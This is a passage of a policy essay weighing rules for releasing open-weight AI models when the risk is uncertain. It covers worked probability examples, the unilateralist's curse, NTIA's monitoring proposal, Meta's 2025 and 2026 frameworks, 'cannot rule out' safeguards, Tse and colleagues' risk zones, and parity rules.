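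If the burden falls on developers, they need a standard they can meet. They may be unable to prove safety if, as Krueger believes, tests can show danger but not safety. Zhang reports that Krueger also told Canadian legislators not to expect any amount of investment to solve this in the foreseeable future. If Krueger is right, a rule that demands proof of safety would stop every capable model, open or closed.

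But a test does not have to prove safety to be useful. Consider a sceptic who starts at the top of the interval and thinks there is a 5% chance of harm. If the tests would expose a share q of dangerous models and all safe ones pass, the sceptic's estimate after a pass should be:

0.05 × (1 − q) / [0.95 + 0.05 × (1 − q)]

This falls below 2% if q is above about 61%. The sceptic would still think the model might be dangerous, but would agree that the expected benefit of releasing it exceeds the expected harm. The remaining dispute is over the value of q, which a developer can at least investigate. It could run its current tests on older models whose harmful uses came to light after release, and count how many the tests would have caught.

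### Resilience instead of restriction

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor reject this style of calculation for AI policy. Besides objecting to the probabilities, they argue that nobody can reliably measure the benefits people lose when governments restrict access to AI. They add that restrictions might make a catastrophe more likely rather than less. People also disagree about how much weight to give the harm of limiting someone's freedom on the basis of a belief that others reasonably reject.

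This objection is a strong reason not to treat an answer like 0.25 as a measurement, but a weaker reason not to do the calculation. A developer has to either release the model or withhold it. One that releases it while accepting that the harm would be fifty times the benefit is acting as if the probability of that harm were below 2%. Writing the probability down lets other people challenge it.

Narayanan and Kapoor want policymakers to look for measures that help under most assumptions, or at least do no damage if the assumptions turn out wrong. They call their strategy resilience, which means improving society's capacity to deal with harm from any source. It includes early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and outside researchers, and incentives for defenders to use AI. These measures would be worth having whether AI turns out to be like past technologies or far more dangerous.

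They put the release of open models in a separate category. They say it makes society more resilient if AI is a normal technology, because more people can defend themselves and no single company's failure affects everyone. But they acknowledge that it might make a superintelligent system harder to control. They advise pursuing such measures cautiously and being ready to change course, but a developer cannot withdraw weights it has already published.

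They also argue that restriction is brittle. It can fail all at once if someone steals the weights of a closed model or finds a cheaper way to train an equivalent. And if most people depend on a few models, an attacker who finds one flaw can use it almost everywhere, as happened with worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. They apply this criticism to restrictions by developers as well as governments, such as removing dangerous knowledge from a model.

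Their 2026 essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, argues that restriction can work only for a limited time. Countries could slow the spread of nuclear weapons because the weapons need enriched uranium, but AI has no comparable physical bottleneck. If a restriction delays the spread of a model by only a few months, they say, the priority should be to strengthen defences before similar models become widely available. They do not expect this to be easy, writing that schools, hospitals and power grids will be at real risk and that governments have done little so far.

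However, a delay of a few months may be enough. In the worked example, a delay that loses a fifth of the benefit is still worthwhile if defenders use it to cut the potential harm by just over a quarter. Building resilience can therefore be a reason to wait as well as an alternative to waiting. The value of a delay depends on whether defenders such as hospitals would use it to fix their systems. A developer should count only the defences that will be in place on the day of release, even if governments should have built more.

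The argument is more persuasive against government bans than as a reason to publish any particular model. Kapoor and Narayanan's criteria for an "extraordinary" intervention include restricting people who are not directly responsible for the harm and bypassing normal democratic processes. A company that holds back its own weights does neither. So it seems consistent to ask for strong evidence both from governments before they prohibit a release and from developers before they make one.

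### When the most optimistic developer decides

A developer's caution may make no difference if another company publishes a similar model. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can freely publish, with minimal evaluation, a model that another would consider too dangerous to release openly. This can happen even if every developer is honest and wants what is best for the world.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) explains why, and one of its examples is another irreversible release. Many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia, but it took only one, the landowner Thomas Austin, who did so in 1859. He reportedly expected a few rabbits to do little harm, but they destroyed large areas of farmland.

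In their model, N developers each estimate the value of a release and go ahead if the estimate is positive. Suppose the true value is −1, so the release would be harmful, and that each estimate has an independent error that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A single developer then has about an 84% chance of correctly holding back. The chance that at least one of them releases is:

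1 − 0.84^N

| Developers able to release | Chance that at least one does |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 10 | 82% |

None of these developers is reckless, and their estimates are right on average. But the outcome depends on the highest estimate, which tends to exceed the truth by more as the number of estimates grows.

Developers can correct for this without talking to each other if each considers what it would mean to be the only one willing to release. If three others had studied an equivalent model and held back, the developer's own estimate of the value of releasing would most likely be too high. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how high that estimate should be before release, assuming that good and bad releases are equally common and that errors are typically as large as the real differences in value. A lone developer should release if its estimate is above 0. With two developers,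 each should require an estimate above 0.54, and with four, above 1. A developer therefore needs to be more confident when more rivals could release a similar model.

*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, examines what happens if everyone reasons like this. In its example, 15 people must each decide whether to publish a risky paper, and each person's private impression of the paper is right 75% of the time. If everyone acts on their own impression, a harmful paper gets out about 99% of the time. In the post's solution, people with a favourable impression publish only about 15% of the time, because they allow for what it would mean if nobody else published. By the post's formulas, a harmful paper then gets out about 43% of the time, and a useful one stays unpublished about 18% of the time. Sharing judgements helps far more than this careful reasoning, since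 if the 15 vote instead, the majority is wrong less than 2% of the time.

*The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), which presents an earlier version of the theory, suggests remedies for groups that cannot agree. Such groups could let one member decide for everyone, but then everyone depends on that person's judgement. A more practical norm is to defer to laws or customs that already prevent people from acting alone. The paper's example is scientific journals that agreed to screen papers after two published studies raised fears about biological weapons.

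The unilateralist's curse does not apply to every open-weight release. If a release is beneficial, having more developers helps, because one overcautious company cannot deprive everyone of it. If an equivalent model is already public, another release may add little harm. Developers that rely on the same flawed test will tend to make the same mistake, so ten of them may be hardly more likely than one to release by error, and consulting one another would not help much. If companies publish weights mainly to win customers or weaken a rival, those incentives may lead them to release too much even with perfect estimates.

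*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* raises a broader objection, noting that Bostrom and his co-authors concede that history does not support their general principle of deferring to the group. People who acted against the prevailing view have sometimes done a great deal of good. This counts against giving every developer a veto over the others, but not against asking an optimistic developer to explain why its rivals might be wrong.

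The developer also has to work out why its rivals withheld their weights. A company that makes its money by selling access to closed models has a commercial reason to keep its weights private, so its decision is weak evidence of danger. The evidence is much stronger when a company that normally publishes its weights tests a model and then withholds it, and other developers with a similar model should want to know what that company found.

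## What rules do developers and governments use when the evidence is unclear?

Developers and governments need rules for releases whose marginal risk is uncertain. Bengio and colleagues call this problem the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act too early may lock in measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. Current and proposed rules differ mainly in whether they let a release go ahead while the risk is uncertain or require the developer to hold back or add protections.

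### Release now and keep watching

In 2024, NTIA found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights, and too little to conclude that restrictions would never be appropriate. It also argued that a ban would make evidence harder to gather, because researchers and regulators learn from models they can study. NTIA's *Recommendations*, a chapter of its report, therefore sets out a monitoring programme for the federal government:

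1. Collect evidence. Officials would support research and arrange audits of leading closed models, whose abilities are a guide to what open-weight models will do later. They would also list possible harms, including unlikely ones, and choose warning signs for each.
2. Evaluate it. Each warning sign would have a threshold, and officials would check whether it had been crossed.
3. Act on it. Officials would consider responses prepared in advance. These could include restricting weights, but also controls on dangerous materials or better email filters.

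For AI-written exploits, for example, the warning sign might be the share of known browser flaws that a closed model can exploit. The threshold might be 10%, and the response might be to help small organisations install security fixes faster. (This example is invented.)

A government cannot remove an ability from public weights, so NTIA wanted officials to track the "policymaking runway", the time between a closed model gaining an ability and an open-weight model matching it. *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, published by NTIA, includes estimates of this gap from commenters on the inquiry. The Center for AI Policy put it at around 18 months, and the company Unlearn.AI at six months to a year. CAISI's 2026 estimate for GLM-5.3 was about four months. These estimates cover different abilities, so they don't establish a trend, but a government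 that needed six months to agree on a response would have been too late for GLM-5.3.

Only part of this programme seems to exist. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the report in January 2025. CAISI tests open-weight models, but it published its assessment of GLM-5.3 after the weights were public. Zhang wrote in June 2026 that government bodies recognise restricting open releases as one of the strongest safeguards, but no clear mechanism exists for acting on this. A monitoring rule without agreed thresholds and responses allows every release by default.

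### Hold back for a named scenario

Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) listed catastrophic outcomes and the threat scenarios that could lead to them. In one scenario, small groups with low or moderate skill become able to carry out complex chemical or biological work. Meta then rated each model by how much it would help with any listed scenario. In April 2026, Meta replaced the framework with its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which changed both the tests and the consequences.

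| Level | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | The model would uniquely enable a scenario and Meta cannot mitigate the risk: stop development | Further development could substantially contribute to a scenario, or deployment could uniquely enable one and Meta cannot mitigate the risk: develop with mitigations |
| High | The model gives significant uplift but does not enable a scenario: do not release | Deployment could substantially contribute to a scenario: deploy with mitigations |
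| Moderate | No significant uplift: release | No substantial contribution: deploy |

Under Meta's 2025 definition, a model "uniquely enabled" a scenario if the scenario would not occur without that particular model. This definition fails when two companies have equally capable models, because each can correctly say that the scenario could happen without its own model, even if it could not happen without at least one of the two. Meta's High risk level, which did not require uniqueness, partly filled this gap, but Meta acknowledged that it had no definitive numerical measure of "significant uplift" and left the judgement to senior staff.

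Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) calls the new version "more rigorous". The test is more rigorous, since a model now need only be a material factor in a scenario to count as High. But the consequences of a High rating are less strict, because Meta can deploy a High model once it has shown that safeguards reduce the risk to moderate.

The softer consequence may change little for open weights. When Meta plans to publish weights, it has to assume that attackers can retrain the model. In one of its example standards for biology, a model must refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time on a test of dangerous requests, and at least 40% of the time under typical attacks. A closed model might meet that standard, but further training can remove an open-weight model's refusals, as OpenAI showed with gpt-oss. Unless Meta finds safeguards that survive retraining,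 it would have to keep a High model's weights private to follow its own rule.

Meta also changed the baseline for its list of outcomes, which includes an outcome only if it is "net new". In 2025 this meant that nobody could achieve the outcome with existing tools. The wording did not exclude AI models from those tools, so each capable model that somebody published could take outcomes off the list. The 2026 version compares with existing tools other than general-purpose AI, so an outcome stays on the list even if existing models make it possible. But Meta still defines an uplift study as a comparison with people who have existing AI models, so the baseline in one of its main tests includes AI that the baseline for the list excludes.

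Meta's new framework makes some allowance for unknown threats. In a footnote, Meta accepts that it cannot anticipate every threat scenario, and its description of the Critical level mentions novel catastrophic risks that it cannot "adequately characterize or bound with current methods". However, these risks appear only as part of the rule about uniquely enabling a scenario, and Meta must be able to simulate the scenario. Meta would have trouble simulating a harm too unfamiliar to characterise, so the rule may not cover it.

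Meta's cyber rule says more clearly what to do when the evidence is uncertain. If a model solves at least 75% of the simple hacking puzzles in any category, with ten tries at each, Meta treats it as High risk and does not deploy it until harder tests are complete. If the tries are independent and the puzzles equally hard, a model needs only about a 13% chance of success per try to reach 75%. A model with a 12% chance would fall just short and would not trigger the harder tests, although an attacker using it could almost certainly solve a given puzzle in a hundred tries.

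### Add safeguards when tests cannot rule out danger

Developers of closed models often act before they have proof of danger. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. OpenAI did this in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks on a computer. As a precaution, OpenAI classified the product as High in biology, while saying it had no definitive evidence that a novice could use it to cause severe harm. Anthropic also could not confidently rule out a dangerous level of help from Claude Opus 4.6, which it released as a closed model.

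Meta now follows the same practice. The *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* rates the model's chemical and biological abilities as probably High before safeguards. The *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report*, which covers a variant of the model, states that Meta was "unable to rule out" that the variant would contribute materially to its threat scenarios without mitigation. Meta again relied on safeguards to lower the risk. Fortune (2026) reported that Muse Spark is proprietary and that Meta hopes to open-source future versions. Meta may have had commercial reasons for keeping the model proprietary, so the decision is not clear evidence that the framework prevented an open release.

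Safeguards can make a release worthwhile whichever end of the risk estimate is right. The invented developer's release brings a benefit of 1, and the developer thinks the chance of a harm of 50 is between 0.5% and 5%. Suppose safeguards on a closed model reduce the benefit by 5% and cut the harm by 90%, to 5.

| Chance of harm | Closed model with safeguards | Open weights, safeguards removed |
|---|---|---|
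| 0.5% | 0.95 − 0.005 × 5 ≈ +0.93 | 1 − 0.005 × 50 = +0.75 |
| 5% | 0.95 − 0.05 × 5 = +0.70 | 1 − 0.05 × 50 = −1.50 |

The closed model's developer can go ahead without resolving the uncertainty because the release is worthwhile across the whole range, but the open-weight developer can't, because that release is worthwhile in only part of the range.

The "cannot rule out" rule has no direct counterpart for open weights. A closed developer that cannot rule out danger adds classifiers, monitors accounts and tightens access if something goes wrong. None of these controls apply once the weights are downloaded. Filtering the training data is only a partial substitute, and withholding the weights may sacrifice most of the benefits of openness instead of 5%.

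An open-weight developer can require its tests to rule out danger before it releases a model. OpenAI tried to rule out danger in gpt-oss by retraining the model for misuse. But if Anthropic is right that tests may soon be unable to give such clear results, this rule would keep even safe models closed.

### Keep a wider margin for open weights

Tse and colleagues, from Z.AI and the AI safety organisation Concordia AI, propose treating an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one. They draw on an earlier framework for AI models in general, which sets "red lines" for unacceptable outcomes and "yellow lines" for early warnings. They consider four dimensions in adapting these lines to open-weight models.

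| Dimension | What the assessor considers | How open weights change it |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment environment | Where people run the model, and who oversees it | Anyone can run it anywhere without monitoring |
| Threat source | Who or what could cause harm | All kinds of attacker get access at once |
| Enabling capability | The abilities that a harm depends on | The assessor counts what a well-resourced attacker could get by retraining |
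| Societal resilience | How well society can withstand harm and recover | Defenders can adapt the model too |

A model crosses the threshold when the first three dimensions together exceed what society can absorb. Whether a given model is acceptable could therefore change from year to year as defences strengthen or weaken.

The framework has no numerical thresholds or formula for combining the dimensions, so two careful assessors could reach different answers. Resilience is especially hard to judge because, as Bengio and colleagues found, there is little evidence on how well resilience measures work against AI risks. Resilience also varies between countries. A developer might judge that its own country can absorb the risk, but people in countries with weaker defences will download the same weights.

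Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones. A model is green if its risk would remain broadly acceptable even after someone removed its safeguards or retrained it for harm. The developer can publish a green model's weights in full, uses staged or restricted access for a yellow model, and suspends the release of a red one. If a model moves into the red zone after its weights are public, only measures outside the model remain.

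A staged release in the yellow zone can still end with public weights. Like any other delay, the stages help only if the developer learns something or defenders use the time, so the developer should state at the start what must happen before the last stage.

Tse and colleagues evaluate marginal risk by comparing a model with existing tools and closed models, then match the amount of scrutiny to the result. A model more capable than the best closed ones gets the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continuous monitoring. A model at the same level gets standard tests, and one well below gets lighter checks. This saves effort, but it ties scrutiny to a model's rank instead of its danger. If a much more capable closed model were released, an open-weight model might qualify for lighter checks without having become any safer. The zones could correct for this, but only if the lighter checks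 can detect that a model has crossed a threshold.

Tse and colleagues' retesting rule is more precise. A developer has to retest the affected parts of a model after any material change to its training data, later training methods, architecture, tools or form of release. A company that tested a model for a closed service therefore can't rely on the old results when it publishes the weights. But these triggers cover only changes by the developer, and after release most changes come from other people. Tse and colleagues also want developers to review periodically whether advances in AI abilities have changed the right threshold, which could catch some of these changes before the next release.

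They are less cautious about which risks to include. The current list covers misuse and accidents. They leave out loss of control over AI systems and systemic risks because they see no substantial evidence that open weights make these worse, but they plan to add them if such evidence appears. This keeps the list focused on documented problems, but it treats doubt about an unlisted risk as a reason to leave it out, even though doubt about a listed risk is a reason for a wider margin.

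### Release because similar models exist

Under a parity rule, a developer may publish a model if similar ones are already available. None of the frameworks above relies on parity alone, but it influences several. Under the 2025 version of Meta's framework, a model might not count as the unique cause of a scenario if a rival is equally capable. Tse and colleagues consider the added risk minimal when an open-weight model only replicates abilities that are already cheap and accessible.

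Parity lets a developer decide without knowing how dangerous either model is, as long as the two are about equally dangerous. This is reasonable if the new model gives attackers nothing extra. But no two models are identical, so the developer has to tolerate some difference. Tse and colleagues, citing Bengio and colleagues, warn that small increases in risk can compound into a substantial one even when each release looks acceptable on its own.

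Suppose that there are 400 successful attacks of some kind each year, and that ten successive releases each raise the number permanently by 3%. (The figures are invented.)

| Releases so far | Attacks per year | Total rise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | – |
| 1 | 412 | 3% |
| 5 | 464 | 16% |
| 10 | 538 | 34% |

The total rise is 1.03¹⁰ − 1, or about 34%. It is more than 30% because each increase also applies to the earlier ones.

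Nobody could detect a single step of 12 extra attacks in the attack records. If attacks happen independently, a yearly count of around 400 typically varies by about 20 through chance. The full rise of 138 would stand out, but by then ten sets of weights would be public. Even then, nobody could tell from the count which release mattered or whether something else caused the rise.

The example assumes that every model gives attackers something new. If the last nine only match the first, the total stays at 3%, and parity is the right rule. To tell these cases apart, an assessor needs both a pre-AI and a post-AI baseline.

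A regulator could also limit the total increase in risk. A 10% limit would allow three releases, which together raise the risk by about 9%, but a fourth would bring the increase to nearly 13%. The fourth developer could fairly object that its model is no worse than the others, and every developer would have a reason to publish before the limit was reached. Better defences would allow more releases. If defenders cut the risk by 3% after each release, the total would hardly change. No single company can track the total, because it depends on everyone's releases, so the task would suit the kind of government monitoring that NTIA proposed.

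### One model under six rules

The evidence is unclear, for example, when a new open-weight model may help novices with biology after retraining, but tests cannot establish whether the help is large enough to matter. In this example, a slightly weaker open-weight model is already public, and several closed models are stronger.

| Rule | Likely decision |
|---|---|
| NTIA's monitoring | Publish, while officials compare the results with their thresholds |
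| Meta's 2025 framework | Publish, unless senior staff judge the uplift significant |
| Meta's 2026 framework | Rate it High, as with Muse Spark, and keep the weights private unless safeguards survive retraining |
| "Cannot rule out" | Offer it only as a closed service with extra safeguards |
| Tse and colleagues' zones | Probably yellow: widen access in stages and decide about the weights later |
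| Parity | Publish |

The evidence is the same in every row, so if a developer reports only its test results, readers cannot tell whether it released the model because the results were reassuring or because its rule allows release when the results are inconclusive.
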